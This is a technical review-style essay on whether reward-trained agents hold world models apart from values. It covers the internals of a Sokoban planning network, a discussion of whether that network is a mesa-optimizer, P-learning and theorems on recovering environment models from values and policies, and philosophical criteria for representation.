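In the second update, these results reach the box's square. "Right" at b2 rises to 1 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.96, while "up" falls to 1 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 0.84. If each direction's activation is now reduced by half of the other's, "right" becomes 1.54 and "up" becomes −0.14, so the agent pushes the box right.

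"Right" wins at b2 because activation has arrived from a route that reaches the target, and "up" loses partly because of a wall two moves away. The calculation never produces a list of complete solutions with a score for each. The actual network spreads this calculation over many overlapping channels in three layers, so the numbers are far less tidy.

### Tests of the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested backtracking by making the negative activations at a wall positive. In a 20-by-20 level, the network then extended the route straight through the wall and failed to find the correct one. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at squares where the activation for a route had halved just after the activation at a neighbouring square became negative. The edit prevented the decline in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure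 to negative activations from other sources, such as the competition between directions.

The test of competition between routes is narrower because it uses a level with two equally good routes. Removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. This shows that the kernels can resolve a tie, but not how often they decide between routes in ordinary play.

The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and route activations faded over long distances. For a more practical test, the researchers replaced its output layers with a small probe for the next action so that it could run on larger boards. It solved zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 extended this to 25 by 25. On a 40-by-40 level, a factor of 1.4 trapped the network in a loop of activations that it couldn't prune.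 One would expect both results if routes grow by passing activation from square to square, since slightly stronger weights should carry routes further and excessive ones should make them hard to remove.

The extension pattern is clear in averages over many kernels, but most of the individual kernels plotted for the "box down" channels do not show it. The network's choices also sometimes change when an apparently irrelevant obstacle changes shape. The analysis doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

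The same features appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each, along with linear extension kernels. Most of the networks also had clear inhibition between directions. In the original network, the method's labels for box and agent channels matched the hand labels with an F1 of only 73.7%. The replication did not cover the ablation and editing results.

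In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared within 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The researchers describe this as a rapid phase transition, but their measure may exaggerate how abrupt it was. It is

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight to other directions. If self goes from −0.01 to 0.01 and cross goes from 0.01 to −0.01, the measure jumps from −1 to 1, though the weights have barely changed. They continued to grow long afterwards, to about 0.5 and −0.2.

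### Rules and preferences in the same weights

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model. They link each square to the next one in the direction of a push because the push moves a box there, and the negative activations at walls rule out moves the game forbids. The kernels also extend routes that the network later prunes and the agent never follows, so they are better evidence of counterfactual information than accurate predictions of the agent's own moves are.

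If Bush and colleagues' network learned similar kernels, that would explain why their probes decoded routes in levels with no agent. Routes would start at the boxes and targets whether or not an agent was there to push the boxes.

A complete transition model would give the next board for any board and move. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such unified representation of the board's future, because the network handles each box separately. The title of the 2025 version referred to "a transition model and value function", but the abstract of the later version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes only "part of a learned transition model", which fits the evidence better.

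The weights combine information about where a push takes a box with a preference for some pushes over others. The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, although nothing in Sokoban's rules favours straight routes. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares, instead of in every permitted direction. If the reward changed so that boxes had to stay off the targets, the links between neighbouring squares would still be correct, but the routes that start at targets would be counterproductive.

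Fact and preference are easier to tell apart in the entity channels, because a target's location doesn't depend on what the agent should do there. But the targets are always visible, so these channels are weak evidence. Some also aren't purely descriptive. One responds to boxes and targets the agent has yet to deal with, and another partly marks squares the agent will visit.

### Path activations and action values

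Each path activation belongs to a square and a direction, just as each action value belongs to a state and an action, and in both cases the option with the highest number is usually chosen. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe path activations as analogous to a value function. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function" in the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

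This agent receives a reward of -0.1 at every step. If one route takes a box to a target in 7 pushes and another takes it to the same target in 13, the longer route's return is 0.6 lower, ignoring discounting and the steps between pushes. An accurate action value would reflect this difference, but path activations do not seem to.

To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's memory so that routes of these lengths each stopped two squares short of the target. Both then reached it, but the longer route arrived with stronger activation and suppressed the shorter one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the shorter one won. The network seems to favour the route that connects first, whatever its total length.

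In ordinary play this usually leads to short routes, because a short route takes fewer updates to complete. The preference for saving steps therefore comes from how routes grow, without any activation that represents the number of steps. The evidence comes from one level with an artificial memory, so it doesn't rule out some sensitivity to route length elsewhere.

Path activations also spread differently from action values. In Q-learning, an action's estimated value changes in response to what happens after the action. In this network, the two ends of a route affect each other, so a problem near the box can weaken a segment near the target. The activations also aren't in units of reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network's separate state-value output probably depends on the number of active squares in the path channels, which would give a rough count of the remaining moves. If they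 are right, the network computes its value estimate partly from a representation of the route.

But the representation of the route also largely combines describing what will happen with directing what the agent does, much as an action value does, although the two measure different things. The same activation predicts a push, competes with alternatives and helps cause the push if it wins. A weak "up" activation at a box's square may be due to a wall further along, a stronger alternative or a distant target, and the activation alone doesn't show which.

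### The mesa-optimizer claim

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The main worry is that the network's objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

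The definition is deliberately about mechanism, so a network that only behaves as if it had a goal would not qualify. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the paper had settled on internal search.

*Pacing outside the box* had already called this network a mesa-optimizer because it benefits from extra thinking time. A commenter objected that the definition requires search, and that the network might instead be using the time to extract more complex features from the board. The analysis of the weights answers much of this objection by showing that the network extends several partial routes, prunes some and selects between others.

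In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches, partly because they could not decode a value for each plan. The newer study weakens that reason. If a route's strength is spread over the squares along it, their probe may have had no single value to find. However, the alternatives in the newer study are routes for individual boxes. Nobody has shown that the network compares complete solutions to a level, which is where most of Sokoban's difficulty lies.

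An explicitly represented objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the path activations as a learned value function, and they consider its lack of a step cost a harmless difference from the training reward. But these activations result from the competition between routes, and no other part of the network uses them to judge the routes. The aim of putting boxes on targets seems to lie in the weights that start routes at targets and strengthen those that connect. A thermostat's aim lies in its wiring in a similar way, which is why the 2019 definition requires more than behaviour that serves a goal.

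The conference slides define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and was itself produced by an optimizer. The Sokoban network meets this definition, but so do much simpler systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an account of the work that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that learned from labelled examples to mark the path between two points in a maze. The network spreads positive activation from the two points and negative activation from dead ends until only the path remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" but not a very useful one to study, because the range of goals it can pursue is so limited. The Sokoban network must handle irreversible moves and several boxes, but its goals are similarly limited to connecting boxes with targets.

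The claim is therefore reasonable if the term covers any learned search towards a fixed end, but the evidence doesn't establish that the network meets the 2019 definition. A further test would be to edit the entity channels to mark a target on an empty square. If the network built a route to that square and the agent pushed a box there, this would show that the channels control where the agent takes boxes. But the edit would change only where a target appears to be, and the aim of pushing boxes onto targets would still be in the weights.

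## Mathematical results on what values reveal about the environment

Taufeeque and colleagues found part of a transition model by examining the weights of a Sokoban network. Other researchers have proved, without examining a network, how much someone could work out about the environment from an agent's values or from what the agent would do for many different goals. This amount depends mainly on how many different rewards the agent has learned about.

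### Two mazes with the same values

Suppose a maze has three columns (a to c), four rows (1 to 4) and no inner walls. The agent moves one square at a time. Entering the goal at a1 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent always takes a shortest route, moving onto a square d steps from the goal has an action value of 0.9^d. The table gives the values of the four moves from b3, first for the goal at a1 and then for a goal at a4.

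| Move from b3 | Leads to | Value, goal at a1 | Value, goal at a4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a3 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Down | b2 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Up | b4 | 0.656 | 0.9 |
| Right | c3 | 0.656 | 0.729 |

With the goal at a1, "left" and "down" have the same value at b3 because they lead to a3 and b2, which are both two steps from the goal. In a second maze, these two moves are swapped at b3, so "left" leads to b2 and "down" leads to a3. Every action value for this goal is the same in both mazes, so someone who knew all of them exactly could not tell which maze the agent was in.

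This is called value equivalence. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with a similar maze and traces the principle to Grimm and colleagues (2020), who wanted to learn models for planning. The ambiguity is convenient for planning, because a planner can do well with a model that gets the values right and other details wrong, but it makes it harder to infer the environment from the values.

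The second goal, at a4, removes the ambiguity. It is one step from a3 and three from b2, so for this goal "left" is worth 0.9 and "down" 0.729, and swapping where the two moves lead would swap these values. The goal at a4 is not enough by itself, because it gives "left" and "up" the same value, but the two goals together give each move a different pair of values. No two squares in this maze are at the same distances from both goals, so the values determine where every move leads, except for moves that start on a goal.

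### The Bellman equation as a linear system

The maze is easy because each move has one outcome. Letcher and colleagues treat the general case with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the states that may follow. For a state s, an action a and a goal g, it is

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′, g), where M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. P is the probability of reaching s′, and M is what reaching it is worth: the reward on arrival plus the discounted value of continuing from there. An agent that learns values for several goals, and takes the current goal as an input, is called goal-conditioned. For such an agent there is one equation per goal, and together they form a linear system:

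MP = Q

M has a row for each goal and a column for each state. An analyst who knows the rewards, the discount factor, the agent's policy and its action values can calculate every entry of M and Q, and then try to solve for the transition probabilities, P. This is the reverse of Q-learning, which finds the values for a given environment.

Suppose that "left" from b3 is unreliable and leads to a3 with probability p and to b2 with probability q, while all other moves work as before. Suppose also that its action values are 0.81 for the goal at a1 and 0.857 for the goal at a4 (0.85725 before rounding). The two equations are

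0.81p + 0.81q = 0.81

0.9p + 0.729q = 0.85725

The first equation requires only that p and q add up to 1. The second then gives p = 0.75. If the agent's second value were too high by 0.01, the analyst would instead calculate p = 0.81, an error about six times as large.

### P-learning step by step

Real agents have too many states for anyone to solve these equations by hand, and their values are never exact. Letcher and colleagues therefore introduce P-learning, which adjusts a model of the environment until it fits the agent's values as closely as possible. Each round has four steps:

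1. Choose a state, an action and a goal.
2. Use the current model to predict the next state.
3. Add the reward for that predicted state to the discounted value that the agent assigns to it.
4. Compare the total with the agent's value for the original action, and adjust the model to reduce the difference.

The environment plays no part in this procedure. The agent's values stay fixed and only the model changes, which is the reverse of Q-learning. When the model is a plain table of probabilities, each update is

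P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged, and α sets the size of the step. In the example, suppose the model starts with p = q = 0.5 and α is 0.5. It predicts 0.81 for the first goal, which is correct, and 0.8145 for the second, which is 0.043 too low. The update raises p to 0.519 and q to 0.516. These add up to more than 1, so they are not yet proper probabilities, but later updates correct this. It takes about 900 updates to bring both within 0.01 of the right answers, because the two squares have such similar values.

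Letcher and colleagues prove that, if α is small enough, the procedure converges to

P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which is the ordinary inverse if M has one and the closest substitute if it doesn't. I is the identity matrix and P₀ is the model's starting guess. The first term contains what the values determine. The second contains the part of the starting guess that the values leave unchanged, and it disappears when M has full rank, so that no column is a combination of the others. With only the goal at a1, a model that started with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 would stay there, because it already predicts 0.81. The analyst might then mistake the starting guess for something the agent had learned.

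### How many rewards are enough

In a deterministic environment, the analyst only has to find the next state whose column in M matches the action's values. This works if no two columns are the same. With a single reward, each column is one number, and Letcher and colleagues prove that these numbers are all different for almost every reward function. They call such rewards generic. The maze's reward is an exception because it treats every square except the goal alike. If the reward for entering a3 were 0.01 lower, "left" from b3 would be worth 0.80 and "down" would still be worth 0.81, so that tie would disappear.

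A single generic reward is therefore enough to identify any finite deterministic environment, but the value identifies the next state only as a serial number identifies a banknote. The number is unique and describes nothing, and it is useful only to someone who has the full list. It must also be precise. If Δ is the smallest difference between any two columns and m is the number of actions, matching is guaranteed to succeed when the error in the values is below

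Δ / (2(1 + γm))

With a smallest difference Δ of 0.01, a discount of 0.9 and four actions, the values must be accurate to about 0.001. Once the error reaches Δ/2, there are environments in which every method fails.

Letcher and colleagues mention two earlier results for deterministic environments. Adamczyk (2025) showed that the converged action values for one goal encode the transitions if the state values satisfy a "reverse Lipschitz" condition. Roughly, this means that states that are far apart must also have values that are far apart. The maze violates this condition, and Letcher and colleagues say it rarely holds in practice. Turner (2022) proved that the environment can be recovered from optimal state values up to isomorphism (a relabelling that preserves its structure).

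If an action can have several outcomes, matching no longer works, because a mixture of outcomes need not match any single column. The table lists conditions under which exact values determine the transitions of a finite environment.

| Environment | Sufficient rewards |
|---|---|
| Every action has one outcome | 1 generic reward |
| At most N outcomes per action, and the analyst knows which states are possible | N − 1 generic rewards |
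| At most N outcomes per action, but the analyst doesn't know which | 2N − 1 generic rewards |
| Any number of outcomes | As many generic rewards as there are states |

The unreliable move fits the second row. If an analyst knows its two possible outcomes, the goal at a4 is enough to work out their probabilities, since these must add up to 1.

For the last row, the rewards need not be generic if the goals span the states. This means that if each goal's reward is written as a list with one number per state, weighted sums of these lists can produce any such list. The simplest set of goals that spans the states has one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. With any spanning set, M has full rank for almost every policy, and for any given policy it lacks full rank at only finitely many discount factors. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state example in which M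 lacks full rank only at γ = 1/√2, about 0.707.

Continuous environments have infinitely many states. In deterministic ones, if each goal is to come within some distance of a point, the proof needs goals throughout the state space and slightly beyond its edges. With smoother, bell-shaped rewards, a finite number of goals can be enough to identify a deterministic environment. For stochastic continuous environments, Letcher and colleagues have proofs only for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal.

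### Environments that no single reward identifies

More information about one reward can't always replace additional rewards. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any number of states from four upwards, there are environments that can't be identified from an agent's action values for any single reward, even if an analyst has those values for every possible policy and discount factor.

The construction has one starting state and three states that the agent can never leave. Suppose these three give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 at every step. In one environment, an action leads to the second state for certain. In another, the same action leads to the first or the third with equal probability. A state that gives reward r forever has value r / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the action has value 2 / (1 − γ) in both environments. The two values stay equal for any discount factor, and the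 policy doesn't affect them because the agent can't influence anything after it arrives.

Another reward, such as 1, 2 and 4, would distinguish these two environments but not some others, because three unknown probabilities have to satisfy only two equations: they must add up to 1 and give the right average. The result doesn't contradict the theorem about one generic reward, which covers only deterministic environments. The result is a stricter version of the example of the two feeding places.

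### Extracting models from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested the theory on agents trained with PQN, a recent relative of DQN. They extracted a model for each of the three versions of FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells in four connected rooms. They then planned inside each model for two goals that the agent had never trained on. One goal was to reach a target and the other was to collect the usual reward, both without entering certain unsafe cells.

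| Version | What a move does | Training goals | Plans in the extracted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Goes the chosen way | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time, otherwise turns 90 degrees left or right | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Goes the chosen way, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

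The first two results follow the theory closely, partly because the researchers designed the experiments to meet its conditions. In the deterministic version, they gave every cell a random penalty, which made the reward generic. In the windy version, they restricted the extraction method to moves that end in the same cell or one of its four neighbours. This reduced the number of unknown probabilities for each move from 68 to five, for which the theory requires four goals.

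Twenty goals is far fewer than the 68 that would guarantee success in the teleporting version. Most moves in that version still have only one outcome, though, and such moves need very few goals. The method also required all probabilities to be non-negative, which rules out many false solutions. A plan can also be near-optimal without a perfect model.

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, whose state consists of two angles, two angular velocities and the position of the fingertip. The agent learned to bring the fingertip to within 0.2 of any of four points, each at a distance of 1 from the centre. Its values were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model predicted the next state with an error of only 0.00012.

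The researchers then planned inside the model with value iteration, a standard planning method, and got close to optimal plans for three new goals: a point twice as far out as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of angular velocities. The velocity result is the most surprising, because no training reward depended on velocity. That goal also lies outside the range of velocities sampled during extraction, so some of this success depends on how well the extracted model extrapolates. An agent with successor features for fingertip position, the kind of unpacked value that Barreto and colleagues proposed, could not have represented the values for either of the last two goals.

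In MountainCar, a car has to gain momentum in a valley before it can climb out. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four positions and another on four velocities. The error between the two extracted models was 0.00017, about 42 times smaller than their error of about 0.007 relative to the true environment. They interpret this as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But both extractions used the same network design, the same sampling and a starting guess in which almost nothing changes from one step to the next, and any of these could produce shared errors.

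The low error figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the car's position has a range of 1.8 but changes by at most 0.07 in a step. If the car's position and velocity are spread evenly over their ranges, a model in which the car never moved would have a mean squared error in position of about 0.0016. If the normalisation divides by the variance in position, that model would score about 0.006, as well as the extracted one. The successful plans are much better evidence, because planning a route requires a model in which the car moves.

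### How poor values can give a good model

Values with an error of 0.57 can still produce accurate predictions, partly because P-learning compares the agent's values with one another and never with the true values. Suppose the agent overestimates every value by 0.5. In Reacher the discount factor is 0.99, so the discounted value of the next state is too high by 0.495, while the value of the original action is too high by 0.5. The comparison is wrong by only 0.005. Training by bootstrapping reduces exactly these step-to-step differences, so an agent's values can be consistent with each other long before they are correct.

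Matching can also tolerate some error. In a finite deterministic environment, a small error in the values doesn't change the recovered model as long as the right state remains the closest match. This doesn't apply directly to Reacher, which is continuous, but there is a similar effect. The extracted model is a small network that has to fit the values for many states and four goals at once, so it can't fit every irregular error in them.

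However, consistency does not guarantee that the model is accurate. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with enough goals, almost any set of action values determines a unique best-fitting model, even if the values are arbitrary numbers. An untrained network would therefore also yield a unique model, but probably a useless one. The researchers also compared Reacher agents trained with 42 combinations of network depth and width. The rank correlation between an agent's performance and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so better agents almost always gave more accurate models. The correlation between an agent's performance and the quality of plans for unseen goals was 0.95.

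These correlations show that the model comes from what the agent learned and not just from the extraction method, but they don't show that the better agents used a model. An agent with better values will usually perform better, and P-learning takes those same values as input, so both measures would improve together even if the agent only looked up values.

### What a goal-conditioned policy reveals

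Many agents have no action values to analyse. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that uses only the agent's choices. It applies to any agent that accepts a wide range of goals and achieves them reasonably well. The environment must be finite and fully visible to the agent, and every state must be reachable from every other.

A goal here can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to the given depth is at least 90% of the best possible agent's.

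The proof uses the agent's choices between alternatives to measure probabilities in its environment. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds. The analyst gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. Both require it to try the door 100 times, but the first requires at most k successes and the second requires more than k. The robot must commit to one with its first action. If attempts succeed 70% of the time, a perfect robot will choose "more than k" when k is below 70 and "at most k" when k is 70 or higher, so the analyst can infer the probability from the value of k at which the robot switches.

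Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.075 for a depth of 101 and 0.0075 for a depth of 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model in this sense if it can handle deep enough goals. Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the limit at a depth of 101 is about 0.005, which is several times P, so an agent can satisfy the conditions without having any information about such an event.

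At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Richens and colleagues show that a better proof would not fix this, because an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next step and still have a policy that reveals nothing about a transition probability. For example, suppose two actions have identical effects in some state, and each leads to x with probability p. If the goal is to be in x at the next step, both actions are optimal whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, so p cannot be inferred from the agent's choice. An action value for the same goal would be p itself. This is why Letcher and colleagues can use single-step goals, which are useless to someone who sees only the policy.

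The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's main condition, because each failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### The 2026 extensions

The original theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half. In the door example, a robot that ignored the door and committed to one alternative by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent. An agent can therefore have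 a failure rate of one half without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, and it is not perfect, then no limit below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. They propose certifying one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, so an agent may pass for only some transitions.

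For a transition that passes certification, the error bound can be much tighter. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and n = 50, Lu and colleagues' formula limits the error to about 0.025, compared with 0.10 under the original theorem. But their certification procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore certify what an agent has learned only if the environment is already known.

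### From the outputs to the hidden layers

All these proofs recover facts about the environment from values or choices, which suggests that the facts can be separated from the reward. The theorems don't imply that a network represents transitions in its activations, though, because they also apply to agents with no hidden layers. Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned both goals in the small maze and stores its 88 action values in a table. An analyst can work out from the table where the moves lead, but the agent only looks up four values and takes the action with the highest. A large enough table of choices would also satisfy the conditions of Richens and colleagues.

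The analyst also compares values across squares and goals, which the network never has to do when it acts. At b3, a goal-conditioned network receives one square and one goal and computes four values. To find out that "left" leads to a3, the analyst must run the network on a3, b2 and the other squares, repeat this for the other goal, and add the known rewards. Q-learning compared the values of successive states during training, so the values contain information about the transitions even if nothing in the network represents those transitions.

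Letcher and colleagues describe the plans in Reacher as hidden generalisation capabilities of the agent. However, the researchers, not the agent, extracted the model and ran value iteration on it. The agent accepts only fingertip positions as goals, so nobody could give it a target velocity. An agent like this fits the use reading of the fused picture, on which an agent cannot apply what it has learned to a new reward without further learning, although its values contain everything an outside planner needs.

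Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also distinguish the environment's true transitions, which they recover, from any model that the agent itself relies on. Their conclusion that there is "no model-free path" to general agents is therefore about what must be recoverable from a capable policy. The proof doesn't exclude an agent with no internal component that predicts the next state. A probe, by contrast, might find knowledge of the environment in the activations of an agent that plans too badly to meet the theorem's conditions.

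The information must still depend on the network's weights, because they produce all of its outputs. A network might compute the value of "left" by first representing a3 and then evaluating a3 for the current goal. It might equally have learned the value for each goal without representing a3. An intervention could distinguish these cases. In the first case, changing the representation from a3 to b2 should lower the value of "left" from 0.9 to 0.729 for the goal at a4 and leave it at 0.81 for the goal at a1. The extension kernels in the Sokoban network are evidence of the first kind of computation.

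Few of the agents that researchers have probed meet the conditions of these theorems. P-learning needs action values, which DRC and AlphaZero's network do not output. Its guarantees also assume that the agent sees the whole state, and the blind navigation agents do not. DQN does output action values, and an Atari console is deterministic, but one generic reward could be enough only if every state had a different value. The console's 128 bytes of memory allow 2^1024 combinations, while a standard 32-bit number can take only about 4.3 billion values. Even if a game uses a tiny fraction of those combinations, many states will have values that are identical or too close for a trained network to distinguish.

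## When decodable information counts as a representation separate from value

Researchers have used probes, interventions and proofs to recover facts about the environment from agents trained on reward. A tree's rings also carry information about its age and which summers were dry, but few people would say that the tree represents its age. A decoded fact counts against the fused picture only if the agent represents it, and does so separately from its goals. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed tests for these requirements, but the same activations can pass one test and fail another.

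### The job a representation does

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey separates the question of what a state represents from the question of what makes it a representation. As Ward explains, Ramsey thinks a state is a representation because of the job it does. It must have content, and the content must matter to how the system uses the state. Ramsey calls the task of describing this job the Job Description Challenge.

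Ramsey rejects the idea that a state represents whatever reliably triggers it. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but its job isn't to represent them. Ramsey calls states that only respond in this way receptors. If they counted as representations, he argues, the theory that thinking involves representations would become the "remarkably boring thesis" that specific conditions trigger some of the states involved. By this standard, a high probe score alone shows only that the agent has a receptor. Ward mentions that Rupert is less strict and counts detectors as representations when they belong to a cognitive system.

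Many philosophers require that a descriptive state can occur when the thing it represents is absent, as when someone imagines a bagel. By this test, a blind navigation agent's memory of a wall it has left behind is a better candidate for a descriptive state than a DQN's encoding of a ball on the screen.

Ward extends the challenge to directive states. Her counterpart to a receptor is a trigger, which reliably causes one specific behaviour. For example, a motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but it doesn't represent the command to contract. On her account, a directive state is a representation only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. A state of the premotor cortex, for instance, can produce grasping with whatever fingers and arm movements the object requires. A contribution is specific, roughly,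 if small changes to the state make corresponding changes to the outcome. Brain activity that keeps a person balanced contributes to throwing a ball, but not in this specific way, so it doesn't represent throwing.

Ward doesn't discuss Sokoban, but her test distinguishes between channels in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed. Suppose a "box right" channel is active at c2. The agent must reach b2 to make the push, and its next move may be up, down or right, depending on its position and the walls. The activation can therefore lead to one outcome through several behaviours, and activating "box up" instead usually changes the outcome, so the box channels seem to qualify as directive representations. The channels that spread the next action across the board are triggers, because each leads to a single move.

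A DQN's action value for "left" also looks like a trigger, since all it can do is make the agent go left. This is a problem for the comparison with pushmi-pullyu representations, because the directive half of an action value would then not be a representation. Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to David Lewis's work on signals reach the opposite conclusion, because they treat a signal as more directive the more closely it is tied to a single response. Ward replies that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. If their criterion were used to decide whether something is a representation at all, the heart would count as telling the blood to distribute nutrients.

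She acknowledges a difficulty with her own test. If we divide behaviours finely enough, every directive state can produce several. For example, a heart beating at 80 and at 90 beats per minute would count as two behaviours. She suggests that the purposes of the explanation or the system using the state might limit how finely we divide behaviours, but she doesn't fully develop either reply.

Even if the box channels pass Ward's test, they pass as directions. Ward allows a state to both carry information and shape behaviour, so the test can't establish that a description is separate from value.

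### Content and format

A model is usually thought to be more than a representation. In *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format*, Butlin (2022) contrasts two views of what distinguishes models from other representations. The leading view among philosophers is that models differ in format. They are structural representations, whose parts are related to one another in the same way as the parts of the thing they represent. A street map is a standard example. Butlin argues that models differ in content, a conception suggested by recent work in AI. In reinforcement learning, the relevant content is normally what follows from each action.

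The choice between these views matters for Sokoban. DRC's designers gave its memory a set of numbers for every square, so even an untrained network has a map-like layout. On the content view, this layout is no evidence of a model. The extension kernels are much better evidence, because they contain information about where a push takes a box. A defender of the format view could reply that the relevant structure is in the learned connections, not the grid. The two views would then agree about this network.

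Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a way to test this kind of content. Let r(s) be the network's internal state when the environment is in state s, and let f(s, a) be the environment's next state after action a. A predictor f̂ is accurate if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Predicting an action's outcome from the internal state must give the same result as taking the action and then encoding what happened. This must hold for every action, including those the agent would never choose. In addition, no two environment states may share an internal state.

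This condition can fail without affecting probes of the current state at all. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state but added noise to its predictions. Decoding remained perfect, with an R² of 1, but the planner's reward fell.

They then tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, three systems that do have a component built to predict what happens next, on three simple control tasks. For each task, they compared predicted with actual internal states over 1,000 episodes of random actions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. In most conditions, probes decoded positions with 0–7% of the error they had on shuffled targets, and velocities with 3–22%. Random actions may have led to situations that were rare in training, which would make the predictions look worse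 than they are in normal use. But the results show that a system can have a component designed as a model and encode its current state well without having the content that Butlin's view requires.

A model-free network has no designated predictor to test this way, so researchers first have to find something in it that functions as f̂. Taufeeque and colleagues partly did this.

### Criteria for a world model

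Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set a lower standard. They require a network to represent the state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The world w is the living room, the camera produces an image α(w), and the first part of the network turns the image into activations f₁(α(w)). The activations contain a world model if

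g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here φ(w) is a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and g is a function that computes this description from the activations. In practice the two sides need only agree approximately. Both functions must be simple, because otherwise anything computed from the activations could be called a model of something. A simple g is often a linear function, called a linear probe, while φ may only need to give a description that a person can understand.

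Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function can read it from the input. This condition can be hard to satisfy. They cite a theorem by Floris Takens that 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a system described by n numbers. A swinging pendulum is described by its angle and speed, so five successive angles are normally enough. If a network receives those angles and a probe can decode the pendulum's speed from its activations, the network may have added no information beyond its input. The same applies to a ball's speed decoded from a DQN that receives four frames.

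A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function can read it from the output, and "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it predictably. It may also be "local", meaning it works only in some situations. The table applies these conditions to four earlier findings. Li and colleagues did not make these judgments themselves, although they mention the blind agents' maps as close in spirit to their definition.

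| Decoded variable | Can a simple function read it from the input? | Can a simple function read it from the output? | Does it affect behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material difference in AlphaZero's network | Yes, it is an exact weighted sum of inputs | Not tested | Not tested |
| Floor plan in a blind agent's memory | Unlikely, since an untrained agent's memory gave much poorer maps | No, because the outputs at the goal should be the same in every house | Probably, since inheriting the memory helps a second agent |
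| Box directions in Sokoban | Largely not, with a macro F1 of 0.25 on the board and 0.93 at layer 2 | Unlikely, because the policy covers only the next move | Yes, edits redirect the boxes |
| Cheese location in the maze agent | Probably, because the cheese is visible | Not tested | Yes, edits redirect the agent |

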